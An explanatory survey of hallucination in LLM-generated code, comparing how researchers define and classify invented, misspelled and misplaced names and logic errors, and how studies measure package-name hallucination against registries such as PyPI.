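# Hallucination in code generation: invented names, logic errors and near-miss typos

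## What does "hallucination" mean when a model writes code?

A large language model is a program that continues text, including source code, and some of the code it writes is wrong. Programmers and researchers often call these errors hallucinations, a term borrowed from research on machine-written prose, but they disagree about what it covers. Some use it only for references to things that don't exist, such as a call to a function that no library contains. Others use it for any generated program that fails to do what the user asked. Two groups can therefore report very different numbers of hallucinations in the same set of programs.

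Research on code hallucination is recent. *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (Gao, Fan and colleagues, 2025) found 5 publications on the subject from 2023 and 20 from 2024.

### How a model produces a program

A language model handles text as tokens, which are whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. At each step, it uses all the tokens so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software around the model picks one, adds it to the text and starts the next step. The software may always pick the most likely token or draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities.

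A model might write `statistics.mean` by producing `statistics`, a full stop and then `mean`. It doesn't look up whether Python's `statistics` library has a function called `mean`. That token is likely because the training text contained the combination many times. The same procedure can produce the name of a function that has never existed by joining plausible fragments, such as `trailing`, an underscore and `mean`.

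Random sampling adds some risk because it occasionally selects an improbable token, as Klassert (2026) points out in *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which models still invented software packages even when they always chose the most likely token. Each token also becomes part of the text that the model continues, so an early error can lead to more errors.

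### Names, modules and tests

Much of a program consists of identifiers, which are the names of variables (stored values), functions (reusable pieces of code), methods (functions that belong to an object) and parameters (a function's named inputs). Modules and packages also have names. A module is a file of code that other programs can load with an `import` statement. A package bundles modules for distribution, and anyone can install packages from public registries such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript.

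Every identifier has a reference set, meaning the names it could validly refer to. These names may come from the language, the installed version of a library, the package registry or the rest of the project. An unresolved name is an identifier that matches no name in its reference set.

The effect of an unresolved name depends on the language. Rust and Java compilers check names before the program runs and fail the build if one is wrong. Python looks up most names only when execution reaches them, so a file with a wrong name can load normally and crash much later. It raises an `AttributeError` if a module lacks the function and a `ModuleNotFoundError` if the module cannot be found. An unknown package name makes the installer fail, unless somebody has registered that name, in which case the installer downloads whatever that person uploaded.

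Most wrong code contains no unresolved name, so programmers rely on tests to find it. A test runs a function only on the inputs its author chose and compares each result with the expected one.

### One function, five errors

Suppose a user asks for a Python function that returns the mean of the last n readings from a sensor. A correct version is short:

```python
import math
import statistics

def recent_mean(values, n):
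    return statistics.mean(values[-n:])
```

`values[-n:]` selects the last n items of the list `values`, while `values[:n]` selects the first n. The code here doesn't use the `math` import, but one of the wrong versions does. Each row below the first changes one thing in the last line.

| What the last line uses | Kind of error | Readings 10, 20, 30, 100 and n = 3 | Readings 10, 20, 30, 40 and n = 2 |
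|---|---|---|---|
| `statistics.mean`, `values[-n:]` | none | 50 | 35 |
| `statistics.maen` | misspelled name | crash | crash |
| `statistics.trailing_mean` | invented name | crash | crash |
| `math.mean` | misplaced name | crash | crash |
| `statistics.median` | logic error | 30 | 35 |
| `values[:n]` | logic error | 20 | 15 |

A misspelled name differs by a few characters from the real name the code evidently needs, and correcting the spelling fixes the code. An invented name has no such counterpart. A misplaced name exists, but in a different place. For example, Python has a `mean` function, but not in `math`. The last two rows show logic errors, where every name resolves and the program runs, but the answer is wrong.

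How closely a wrong name resembles the right one is a poor guide to the error's effect. The usual measure of similarity between two strings is edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one into the other. Turning `mean` into `maen` takes two substitutions, and turning it into `median` takes two insertions, a `d` and an `i`. Both errors are at distance two from the right name, but `maen` stops the program, while `median` returns 30 instead of the correct 50.

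The last column shows how a test can miss an error. For the readings 10, 20, 30, 40 and n = 2, `median` returns 35, which is correct. The median of two numbers is always their mean, so no test with n = 2 can distinguish the two functions.

### From summaries to programs

*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) traces the technical use of the word to computer vision, where it was a favourable term for adding plausible detail to an image to sharpen it. In text generation the word became negative, and the survey gives its standard definition there as generated content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content".

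Research on automatic summaries gave this definition its clearest form, since a summary has an obvious source in the document it summarizes. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) divides hallucinations into intrinsic ones, which misrepresent what the document contains, and extrinsic ones, which add material from outside it. Ji and colleagues give the example of a news text reporting that the US regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary that gives the year as 2021 contains an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the text. A summary that adds that China has begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine contains an extrinsic one because the text neither supports nor contradicts the addition, which may even be true. In this tradition, whether an output is a hallucination depends on how it relates to its source, regardless of whether it is true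 or good.

Much of the disagreement over definitions is about what generated code should be faithful to, since it has no single source document. Miranda-Pena and colleagues start from a textbook definition of hallucination, a response that is not faithful to the facts of the world, and take those facts to be the existing libraries, their interfaces and any context the user has supplied. A call to a function that doesn't exist violates such a fact, but a missing bracket does not, and they compare it to a grammatical slip in prose. Klassert instead compares the code with the user's request, so a program that runs but departs from the requirements is unfaithful even if every name in it is real. If the user asked for the mean, `statistics.maen` is a hallucination under both definitions, while `statistics.median` is a hallucination under Klassert's and an ordinary bug under Miranda-Pena's.

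The idea of an extrinsic hallucination transfers less well to code. Writing a program usually involves making up names that the request never mentioned. If a model defines a function called `trailing_mean` and then calls it, the name resolves and the code is fine. An invented name is a fault only when the code assumes it already exists in a set that somebody else controls, such as the functions in a library.

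### The narrow use and the broad use

The programmer Simon Willison (March 2025) gives the plainest statement of the narrow use in *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes*. He defines a hallucination in code as a reference to something that does not exist at all, and treats bugs and other mistakes as a separate issue. He calls hallucinations the least dangerous mistakes because running the code exposes them. Read strictly, his definition covers the first three wrong versions of the function but not the last two.

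The narrow use is valuable because anyone can settle a case by checking the library or the registry, without knowing what the user wanted. It also identifies a group of errors that share a specific fix, since a lookup that catches `trailing_mean` won't catch `values[:n]`.

It still handles some cases badly. A package name that refers to nothing today may refer to an attacker's upload next week. A name can also exist by coincidence. *Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) describes a model that recommended installing `pywfm` to read waveform files from an oscilloscope. PyPI has an unrelated machine-learning tool from 2015 with that name, so the lookup succeeds even though the recommendation is baseless.

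Miranda-Pena and colleagues define hallucinations as "code that would work if imagined functions or arguments existed", but they measure them by the share of outputs that end in one of four kinds of Python error: attribute, import, type and module-not-found errors. This measure cannot separate a misspelling from an invention, because `maen` and `trailing_mean` raise the same `AttributeError`. It also includes errors that involve no imagined function, such as the `TypeError` Python raises when code adds a number to a piece of text.

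The broad use comes in several strengths. Klassert counts code that fails to run and code that runs but departs from the requirements. *Hallucination in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025), a case study from the car industry, lists missing brackets and wrong indentation as syntactic hallucinations. Voronkova, Trofimov and colleagues (2026), in *CodeTD*, equate hallucination with functional incorrectness: if the program fails its tests, it is a hallucination. Their reason is practical. They are building a detector that warns of wrong code before anyone runs it, and they want it to catch the bad outcome whatever the root cause. By their estimate about 78% of incorrect programs from modern code models contain logical errors, as opposed to code that fails to parse or crashes. A detector confined to missing names would ignore most of what goes wrong. (Several of their benchmarks consist of short,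 self-contained functions, which give a model few library names to get wrong, so the share may well be lower for code that leans on libraries.)

*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) presents a formal definition that starts from a function f, which assigns each input s its one correct output f(s). A model h hallucinates if, however much it is trained, h(s) differs from f(s) for some input s. This definition leads to a proof that every computable model hallucinates on some f. The theorem is about error in general and has little to do with invented functions. The definition also fits programming only loosely, because a request for code has many correct answers, and `sum(values[-n:]) / n` would have served the user as well as `statistics.mean`.

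The broad use is relevant, because users care whether the program works, and convenient, because a test suite can label thousands of programs without human judgment. But it makes "hallucination" mean the same thing as "wrong". If a model's hallucination rate falls by half, a reader cannot tell whether it has stopped inventing functions or has become better at arithmetic. The labels also miss any error that the tests miss. If the only test used n = 2, for example, `statistics.median` would be labeled correct.

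Dasu and colleagues take a position between the two. They define a code error as a defect in a grounded program, meaning one whose algorithm and library functions exist. A code hallucination relies on something unreal or impossible, such as a module that nobody has written or a claim that a theorem rules out. To tell them apart, they ask whether a flawless debugger could repair the program while keeping the algorithms and libraries it relies on. A quicksort with a wrong boundary can be repaired this way, so it is an error. Code that imports a nonexistent module is a hallucination, because the import has to be removed.

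The test works well in clear cases, where it classes `values[:n]` as an error and `trailing_mean` as a hallucination. It conflicts with the underlying definition on `maen`. The name does not exist, which makes it a hallucination, but a debugger could fix it by swapping two letters, and the code would still rely on the same real function. How to class `median` depends on the context. When a model picks a real function for the wrong purpose, Dasu and colleagues call it an error if the function could meet the requirement on some reading, and a hallucination if the model claims behaviour that the function lacks. Using `median` is therefore an error if the user asked loosely for "the average", but it becomes a hallucination if the model adds a comment saying that `median` returns the mean.

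Their results show why the distinction matters. They gave 17 models requests that nobody could fulfil, such as using a package that was never published or an algorithm that contradicts a theorem. They chose impossible requests because any attempt to solve one is ungrounded, whereas on a solvable task a bug and a fabrication both appear as a failed test. Of the hallucinated responses, 47% installed, imported or called something that does not exist. Another 43% contained code that could compile and run, and the only false claims were in a name, a comment or the explanation. Willison's definition, applied to the code alone, would miss that second group. These proportions depend on the mix of impossible requests, so they can't be used as estimates for everyday programming.

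Sometimes both uses appear in one work. Gao and colleagues define code hallucination narrowly, as plausible output that relies on fabricated, non-existent or unsupported elements, and distinguish it from a generation error. Yet their table of categories includes a bubble sort written when the user had asked for a merge sort, although both are real algorithms. The review lists the difference between hallucinations and ordinary mistakes among the field's open problems, which seems fair.

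### Slips and mistakes

Psychologists were classifying human errors by intention long before anyone had to classify a model's. *Categorization of Action Slips* (Norman, 1981) defines a slip as an action that was not what the person intended. In one of Norman's examples, a driver sets out for the fish shop along a route that is mostly the same as the way home. Where the two routes split, the driver turns towards home out of habit. An error in choosing the goal does not count as a slip.

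James Reason, in the chapter *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, classifies errors by asking whether the person intended to act and, if so, whether the actions went as planned. If they didn't, the error is a slip, or a lapse when memory failed. If they went as planned but still missed the goal, the plan was at fault and the error is a mistake. For example, a doctor who writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 has made a slip, while one who applies the wrong formula for the dose has made a mistake.

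Of the five wrong functions, `maen` looks like a slip and `trailing_mean` like a mistake, in which the writer sincerely relies on something that doesn't exist. The other three could be either. A programmer might write `median` while meaning `mean`, or might think the user needed the median, and the code would be the same. Answering Reason's questions requires knowing what the writer intended, and with people there are ways to find out. Norman, for example, analysed only slips that the person or an observer had written down at once, where possible with a note of what the person had been thinking.

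For a model, the plan that many models write out before they act could stand in for the intention. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), a study of failures in AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools), has a category called action mismatch for actions that contradict the agent's own reasoning. If a model writes that it will average the last n readings and then produces `values[:n]`, which selects the first n, the error resembles a slip. It may not be one, because the written plan need not be what determined the code.

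Another candidate is what the model gets right on other occasions. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) asked three small models each trivia question six times. If the right answer never appeared, they attributed the failure to missing knowledge. If it appeared all six times, they counted the model as knowing the answer and asked again with a changed prompt. The models then got between 4% and 24% of these questions wrong, depending on the model and the prompt. One model had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox when told to be factual and precise.

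Adding an instruction to answer accurately fixed between 9% and 51% of the errors that models made despite knowing the answer, but never much more than 3% of the errors they made because they didn't know it. The difference between these two kinds of error is probably the closest thing a model has to the line between a slip and a mistake. The same procedure could work for code, since a model that writes `statistics.mean` under five phrasings of a request and `math.mean` under the sixth is in a different state from one that writes `math.mean` every time. The experiment covered only short factual answers and left out questions that a model got right some of the time.

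The analogy is weakest on how people catch their slips. People often notice a slip as they make it, and sometimes just before, so Norman infers that the mechanism that monitors actions is separate from the one that selects and executes them. The token loop has no separate monitor, although a model can comment on earlier tokens in later ones. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, found that agents never detected their first mistake in 38.5% of the runs that contained one. Agents on software tasks were especially bad at noticing their own errors, but they often recovered because the programs they ran gave them feedback. `maen` produces such feedback as an error message, but `median` produces none until somebody runs a test on readings whose mean and median differ.

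## What kinds of error do the published taxonomies distinguish?

A definition of hallucination determines which wrong programs count, but researchers also need to classify those programs to find out which errors are most common. Some classify them by what the code contradicts, and others by what happens when it runs. One group read several hundred failed programs and named the patterns they saw. The method of classification determines, for example, whether `maen` and `trailing_mean` belong in the same class.

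### Sorting by what the code contradicts

Research on prose often sorts hallucinations by whether the text conflicts with the user's input, the model's earlier output or facts about the world. *Beyond Functional Correctness* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) adapts this scheme to code. In a requirement conflict, the code does something other than what the user asked, such as multiplying numbers instead of adding them. In a code inconsistency, parts of the program conflict with each other, as when it uses a variable it never defined or contains a line that can never run. Knowledge hallucinations contradict facts about algorithms, mathematics or, most often, libraries and the project at hand.

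Liu and colleagues define hallucination more narrowly than these classes suggest. They count only explicit conflicts, which a reader can see without working through the program's logic. In one of their examples, the requested number sequence has 3 as its second term. One program sets that term to 1, so it contradicts the request and counts as a hallucination. Another has the right starting values but crashes because it computes some terms from later ones that it hasn't reached yet. They call this a reasoning error and exclude it, along with syntax errors, unfinished code and programs that do only part of the job.

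They intend the restriction to reserve "hallucination" for cases where a model failed to retain or recall information, as opposed to cases where it had the information and reasoned badly. The finished code doesn't show which happened, so they take an obvious conflict as a sign of failed recall. That is a guess, and one of their own examples casts doubt on it. A model got exclusive-or, a basic operation on bits, wrong. They classified this as a knowledge error, while conceding that the model might have remembered the definition and made a mistake turning it into code.

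Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Hallucinations in Practical Code Generation*, use a similar division for functions that belong to a larger software project. They distinguish conflicts with the task's requirements, with factual knowledge and with the project's context. A factual conflict differs from a project conflict in that the relevant fact is public. For example, one model wrote `datetime.timedelta(year=1)`, which is a factual conflict because Python's public documentation shows that the function has no `year` parameter. Another model called `generate_default_schema()` in a project whose real function was `generate_default_observer_schema_dict()`. This is a project conflict because only someone who had seen the project's files could have known the name. The distinction is useful because training can teach a model public facts, but the model can learn a private name only from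 the project itself.

Zhang and colleagues count more kinds of failure as hallucinations than Liu and colleagues do. They recorded a hallucination when a model ignored a requirement to handle time zones, whereas under Liu and colleagues' stricter rules the program would only be incomplete. Zhang and colleagues also include code that is slow, badly styled or insecure, such as a program that reads a data file with `yaml.load` instead of the safer `yaml.safe_load`.

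### Sorting by what happens when the code runs

*CodeHalu* (Tian, Yan and colleagues, 2024) bases its taxonomy on the results of running the code. Its detection procedure gives many models the same programming problems and first checks whether a model has got stuck repeating itself or has produced gibberish. If so, it records that state. Otherwise, it runs the program on the problem's test cases one at a time and records a state whenever the program crashes or returns the wrong output. It then merges identical states and counts them. A pattern that occurs often across many models counts as a common hallucination.

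With 17 models, this yielded 18 states, which the team grouped into four classes. Mapping hallucinations are mistakes about the type or structure of data, such as reading a list position that doesn't exist. Naming hallucinations are references to undefined variables, missing attributes or missing modules. Resource hallucinations make a program run out of memory or exceed a numerical limit. Logic hallucinations include wrong answers, repetition and gibberish. There is no class for syntax errors because the models made very few, at an average rate of 0.002 over about 106,000 samples.

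Counting how many models make an error shows how common it is, but not whether it is a hallucination, unless the word just means failure. If most models fail a problem because it is hard, their wrong answers count as logic hallucinations. Tian and colleagues accept this consequence. They define a code error as a problem that makes a program stop and treat all such errors as a subset of hallucinations, so a program that crashes on an undefined variable `N` contains both a code error and a hallucination.

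Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in the survey *Hallucination by Code Generation LLMs*, merged earlier schemes into one that also classifies errors by what an observer can see. Code with a syntactic hallucination breaks the grammar of the language or stops mid-program. Code with a runtime hallucination parses but then crashes. Functional hallucinations make a program run but do the wrong thing, and quality hallucinations leave it insecure, inefficient or hard to maintain. They argue that anyone can apply these classes without knowing how the model works or what it was trained on. They built the scheme from other people's papers, so it has no labelled programs or percentages of its own.

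Lee and colleagues' distinction between syntactic and runtime errors fits Python better than Java. A Java compiler rejects a misspelled method name, but by their definitions the error is neither syntactic, because the line is grammatical, nor a runtime error, because the program never runs.

### Sorting by recurring pattern

Tambon, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2024), in *Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code*, described bugs without deciding in advance which were hallucinations. They read programs that had failed their tests and found ten patterns. The most frequent was Misinterpretation, where the program does something other than what the request intended. Next came Missing Corner Case, where the program works except on some unusual inputs. Other patterns include sticking too closely to an example in the prompt and adding an unrequested step. In one case, a model that was supposed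 to list a program's options also sorted them, which made the output wrong.

Two of the ten involve names. A Hallucinated Object is something the code uses that neither exists nor is defined in the program. One model, asked to turn file paths into search patterns, wrote a single line that called a nonexistent function, `find_path_to_glob`. Tambon and colleagues noticed that when models struggle with a task, they call an imaginary helper that does the whole job, usually with a name built from words in the prompt. A Wrong Attribute is an incorrect or nonexistent name attached to a real object or module, such as `flags` on an object that has no such attribute.

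A third pattern, Silly Mistake, covers redundant or pointless code, such as an `if` statement whose branches both do the same thing. Despite its name, it does not cover spelling errors.

### The running example under five schemes

None of these groups classified the wrong versions of `recent_mean`, but their definitions settle most of the placements.

| Wrong version | Liu and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Tian and colleagues | Lee and colleagues | Tambon and colleagues |
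|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `statistics.maen` | knowledge | factual knowledge | naming | runtime | Wrong Attribute |
| `statistics.trailing_mean` | knowledge | factual knowledge | naming | runtime | Wrong Attribute |
| `math.mean` | knowledge | factual knowledge | naming | runtime | Wrong Attribute |
| `statistics.median` | requirement conflict | task requirement or factual knowledge | logic | functional | Misinterpretation |
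| `values[:n]` | requirement conflict, or no hallucination | task requirement | logic | functional | Misinterpretation |

The first three rows are identical in every column because none of the five schemes distinguishes a misspelled name from an invented or misplaced one. Researchers therefore can't use these classes to measure how often models make typos, however careful the annotation. Four of the schemes separate the bad names from the two logic errors, but Zhang and colleagues' scheme could put `median` in the same class as the bad names.

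The logic errors are harder to place. Zhang and colleagues class it as a factual conflict when the model chooses a real function that resembles the right one but suits a different situation. `median` fits that description, but it could equally be classed as a failure to meet the task's requirements. `values[:n]` looks like an explicit conflict, because it takes the first values when the request was for the last. But an annotator who thought the model had mixed up the two ends could call it a reasoning error, in which case Liu and colleagues wouldn't count it.

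An error's classification can depend more on small differences in notation than on the nature of the error. In Tambon and colleagues' scheme, the invented function `trailing_mean` is a Wrong Attribute when it has the prefix `statistics.`, but would be a Hallucinated Object without it.

The 2025 systematic review by Gao and colleagues separates typos from inventions, though outside its own classes of hallucination. It contrasts `pritn("Hello")`, which the reviewers call a mistake, with a confident call to `calculateSquareRoot()` when the library has no such function, which they call a hallucination. The examples are well chosen, but the reviewers' description of `pritn` as a syntactic slip is questionable, because the line is grammatical and fails at the name lookup, just as a call to an invented function does. Their list of mistakes also includes wrong logic and incorrect answers, so their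 division separates the typo `maen` from the invented name `trailing_mean` but groups it with the logic error `median`.

The taxonomies put references to things that don't exist in several categories. In Zhang and colleagues' scheme, a nonexistent parameter is a factual conflict, while a package missing from the installation (`_lfu_cache`), a missing project function and a missing file path fall into three subclasses of project conflict. Gao and colleagues put `np.linear_regression`, which the numerical library NumPy doesn't have, under knowledge and an assumed `openai.ChatAPI` under compatibility with the environment, although both are names that a public library was supposed to contain.

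That scheme was meant to unify earlier ones, including those of Liu and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues. Gao and colleagues describe hallucination as "pervasive yet inconsistently defined" across fields, and cite an earlier review of fourteen databases that called for a common terminology. They also found that some test collections for code focus on library calls and others on whether the program works, and that few record both. Nobody can convert a count made under one definition into a count under another unless the same programs have both labels.

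### A new name for bugs?

Lee and colleagues' four classes would apply equally well to code written by people, who also produce syntax errors, crashes, wrong results and programs that are hard to maintain. The same is true of most of Tian and colleagues' classes. These broad schemes could therefore be read as taxonomies of bugs in general. Tambon and colleagues' taxonomy supports this reading, since it covers many of the same errors and uses the word "hallucinated" for only one pattern in ten.

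One defence of the term "hallucination" is that it marks a different cause from other errors. Liu and colleagues show that hallucination is not the same as failure. Of the 1,962 programs in their study that contained errors, 899 had no hallucination, and another 71 programs had a hallucination but no error, as can happen when the offending line never runs. Annotators can therefore apply the definition separately from the test results, but these counts don't show that the two groups of errors arise differently inside the model. The annotators attributed 81% of the hallucinatory programs to the model itself, but they used that label whenever the prompt had no obvious flaw.

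Gao and colleagues trace hallucinations to overgeneralization and overconfident guessing. The claim about overconfidence could be tested, because a model's probabilities give some indication of its confidence, but none of the groups that labelled programs measured them. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2025), since updated to cover 126 studies up to June 2026, treats hallucination as a cause and classifies the bugs separately. It attributes a substantial proportion of functional and stability bugs to hallucination. Separating cause from symptom avoids the objection that "hallucination" is just a new name for bugs, but someone still has to establish the cause of each bug.

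Another reply is that hallucinations are more plausible than mistakes. Gao and colleagues describe mistakes as relatively easy to spot, and hallucinations as convincing and misleading. Tambon and colleagues found evidence against this when they asked 34 practitioners and researchers to rate how hard each pattern was to diagnose. Respondents rated Hallucinated Objects as easy, and several mentioned that code editors flag many bugs as soon as they appear. They rated Missing Corner Case the hardest, and also found Misinterpretation and unrequested additions harder than the rest. These are opinions from a small group, not measurements of how many bugs people found. Still, if plausibility is the reason for giving an error a special name, that reason applies more to `median` than to `trailing_mean`.

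Tambon and colleagues suggest another distinction, based on whether people make the same errors. Programmers seldom call a function that doesn't exist, in part because their editor would warn them. This is probably the most promising argument for a separate word for invented names, although the study had no sample of human code for comparison. The argument doesn't apply to misspelled names, since people can also make typos like `maen`.

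### The counts behind the schemes

Three of the four studies that labelled programs took tasks from CoderEval, a collection of functions from open-source projects with tests for each. Liu and colleagues also used HumanEval, a set of 164 short, self-contained Python tasks. Tian and colleagues used APPS, a set of harder programming problems. In the table, kappa measures how much annotators agree beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

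| Study | Programs and models | Labelling and agreement | Share of each class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 3,120 Python and Java programs from CodeLlama, two sizes of DeepSeek-Coder, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 | two experts for the first 500, then ten annotators with two per program; kappa 0.76 to 0.96 | requirement conflict 39.6%, knowledge 34.9%, code inconsistency 25.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 13,800 Python programs from GPT-3.5, CodeGen, PanGu-α, DeepSeek-Coder, CodeLlama and StarCoder2 | two authors for the first tenth, three volunteers for the rest; no agreement score | task requirements 43.5%, factual knowledge 31.9%, project context 24.6% |
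| Tian and colleagues | 8,883 samples from 699 Python tasks; 17 models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 | execution results, which the team grouped by discussion; no agreement score | logic 40.7%, mapping 25.8%, naming 20.9%, resource 12.7% |
| Tambon and colleagues | 333 failed Python programs from CodeGen, PanGu-Coder and Codex | two reviewers and a third to settle disputes; initial agreement about 78% | Misinterpretation 20.8%, Missing Corner Case 15.3%, Hallucinated Object, Silly Mistake and Incomplete Generation 9.6% each, Wrong Attribute 8.6%, unrequested additions 8.2%, over-reliance on the prompt 6.5%, Syntax Error 6.1%, Wrong Input Type 5.9% |

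The taxonomies' agreement figures aren't comparable. Tambon and colleagues let reviewers give a program any number of labels, and 38% of the programs received more than one, so they could not compute a kappa. Tian and colleagues report that 16 experienced respondents rated their classification 91% reasonable, which measures approval of the scheme rather than whether two people would classify the same program the same way. Liu and colleagues have the best evidence of consistency, but they doubt that strict criteria could remove all subjectivity, because meanings have no sharp boundaries.

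All these shares are out of date as a description of what models get wrong. The newest model in the table, DeepSeek-R1, dates from January 2025, and later models have surpassed all of them. The mix of errors had already begun to shift within the studies. In four of Liu and colleagues' five models, the most frequent hallucination was behaviour that contradicted the request. In DeepSeek-R1, which hallucinated least, it was the third most frequent, and errors about libraries and projects made up a larger share than in any other model. Similarly, missed corner cases accounted for 24% of the labels for Codex, the strongest of Tambon and colleagues' three models, and 6% of those for CodeGen.

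The prompts also had a large effect. Liu and colleagues gave the models a description of each task but none of the surrounding project code, so a model that needed a private function had to guess its name. When they added relevant project code to the smallest model's prompts, the number of hallucinatory programs in a sample of 144 fell from 62 to 29. Tambon and colleagues avoided the problem by leaving out functions that depended on the rest of a project. They reasoned that a human programmer would struggle with those functions too.

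Similar percentages can also cover different sets of errors. The 39.6% for requirement conflicts leaves out incomplete programs and faulty reasoning, while the 43.5% for task requirements includes missing functionality and poor code quality.

Tian and colleagues selected test problems on which a given type of error had been frequent, so the share of each type in their results reflects how many samples they collected for it. This selection also inflates the failure rates they measured, which run from 33% for GPT-4 to 62% for Gemma-7B.

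No row gives the share of unresolved names. Tambon and colleagues come closest, since Hallucinated Object and Wrong Attribute together make up 18% of their labels, but Wrong Attribute can also include real attributes used wrongly. In Liu and colleagues' data, library and project errors account for 26% of hallucinations and undefined variables for another 17%, but the 26% includes both functions that don't exist and misuse of ones that do. To separate the two, a researcher has to check each name against its reference set instead of labelling the whole program.

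## When does a name count as hallucinated, and how often does it happen?

Most large-scale checks of names in model-written code cover packages, because public registries publish complete lists of package names. These checks don't measure how often models invent functions such as `trailing_mean`. Even for packages, published hallucination rates range from below 4% to above 60%, partly because models differ and partly because researchers counted differently.

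### The existence test

The test has four steps: extract the name, choose the reference set, fix a date or version, and look the name up.

Extracting package names from Python code is hard because `import` statements name modules, while registries list packages. For this reason, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) avoided import statements in *We Have a Package for You!*, the first large study of invented packages. They searched each answer for install commands such as `pip install`, which appeared in only 7% of the output. They also showed the model its own code and asked which packages the code needed, then showed it the original question and asked which packages would help. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to newer models but took the names from install commands and import statements in the answers themselves.

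The reference set depends on how the code uses the name. An import can refer to an installed package, the language's standard library or another file in the user's project. An install command can refer only to the registry. Go has no central registry like PyPI, because a Go package's name is usually the web address of its code. Haque, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Secure or Suspect?*, therefore tested whether the address in each generated install command responded to a web request. They concede that Go can sometimes install a package from an address that doesn't respond. An address can also respond without hosting any Go code. The 40.6% they report for their smallest model on questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow could therefore be too high or too low.

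The test also needs a date, because people add packages to the registries every day. Spracklen and colleagues used lists from 10 January 2024. Churilov collected the models' answers in April 2026, checked the registries in November, and compared each package's creation date with the time of the answer. A name counted as hallucinated if its package didn't exist when the model wrote it, even if somebody registered the name later.

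Whether a function exists depends on the library version, much as a package's existence depends on the date. Python added `statistics.fmean` in version 3.8 and removed `fractions.gcd` in version 3.9, so a call to either can work on one computer and fail on another. Unless the prompt specifies a version, the researcher has to choose one, and that choice determines whether some calls are correct.

Removed packages contribute very little to the same problem. Spracklen and colleagues identified 12,871 packages that had disappeared from PyPI since 2022 or earlier. These accounted for only 133 (0.17%) of the 76,489 distinct Python names their models hallucinated. New packages probably matter more, since all 16 models they tested on Python had higher hallucination rates on questions and packages that had become popular within the past year.

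A lookup can fail if a registry is overloaded or returns an error. Churilov looked up each name through two services per registry, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart, and counted it as absent only if all four lookups found nothing. If the services disagreed, Churilov classed the name as "unknown" and did not count it as a hallucination.

### Import names and package names

A package's install name can differ from its import name. Programmers install the image library Pillow with `pip install Pillow` but import it with `import PIL`, and they import the package `scikit-image` as `skimage`. Looking up an import name on PyPI shows only whether a package of that name exists, not whether the import works. If no such package exists, a test that relies on this lookup marks correct code as a hallucination.

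Churilov corrects for this with a public table that maps about 1,157 common import names to their packages. If a name appears only in import statements and the table links it to a real package, the code is correct. If a model also puts the name in an install command, it remains a candidate hallucination even if the import is correct, because the installer fetches whatever package has that exact name.

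Standard-library modules cause a similar problem. Python programs can import `os`, `math` and `json` without installing anything, so these modules have no entry on PyPI, and a check against PyPI alone counts them as hallucinated. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026) asked eight small open models to recommend packages for programming tasks, then checked the answers with and without the standard library in the reference set. Leaving it out raised the average Python hallucination rate from 24.7% to 32.3%. When the models first reviewed and revised their own answers, the increase was 9.4 percentage points. For Ruby, it was only about 2 points.

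The error can also change which method looks better. With the standard library included, the self-revising models had a slightly lower Python hallucination rate than models that always chose the most likely token (19.0% against 19.3%). With it left out, their rate was higher (28.4% against 27.4%). Researchers choose between methods on gaps this small.

The size of the correction depends on how the names were collected. Churilov, who took names from code, found no standard-library modules among the candidate hallucinations. A model that has to list useful packages has more chances to include `os`. Telling a user to install `os` is bad advice, but the model hasn't invented the name.

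### Names that belong to something else

Some names exist but are still wrong where they are used. The package `tabula-py` reads tables from PDF files, and code imports it as `tabula`, but PyPI also has a separate package registered as `tabula`. `import tabula` is correct if the user has installed `tabula-py`, while `pip install tabula` fetches the wrong package. In the install command, `tabula` is a misplaced name, and a registry lookup won't detect the error because the name is registered.

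Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, tried to detect such cases. They gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama model 300 Python requests, 105 of which they had designed to provoke invented names, and passed its failures to a larger model. Their detector looks up each name on PyPI. If the name exists, a classifier judges whether the package looks genuine, based mainly on whether its PyPI record includes a maintainer and a link to GitHub. The detector flagged 179 of 823 names, and 90 of those 179 were registered on PyPI. Raj and Sahu conclude that about half of the hallucinated recommendations already exist there as squatted names or poor lookalikes.

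Of the 90 flags, 54 are for import names of well-known libraries: `pil` (36), `faiss` (10), `tabula` (4), and `haystack`, `camelot` and `skimage` (4 together). The detector collects names from import statements as well as install commands, so many of those 54 flags may refer to correct code.

Raj and Sahu have a table of import names, but their detector consults it only if PyPI has no package with the name being checked. If the detector consulted the table first, an attacker could register a common import name and bypass the classifier. The rule is reasonable for a security tool, where some false alarms are acceptable, but it makes the flags a poor measure of how often models hallucinate. They also say they haven't checked each registered name to see whether its package is legitimate.

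A hallucinated name can also be a real package in another language's registry. *PackMonitor* (2026) explicitly includes these cases, defining package hallucinations as names that don't exist or don't fit the ecosystem. Of the distinct Python names that Spracklen and colleagues counted as hallucinated, 8.7% were real JavaScript packages. A lookup on PyPI catches most of these, but a lookup in a combined list of all registries would miss them.

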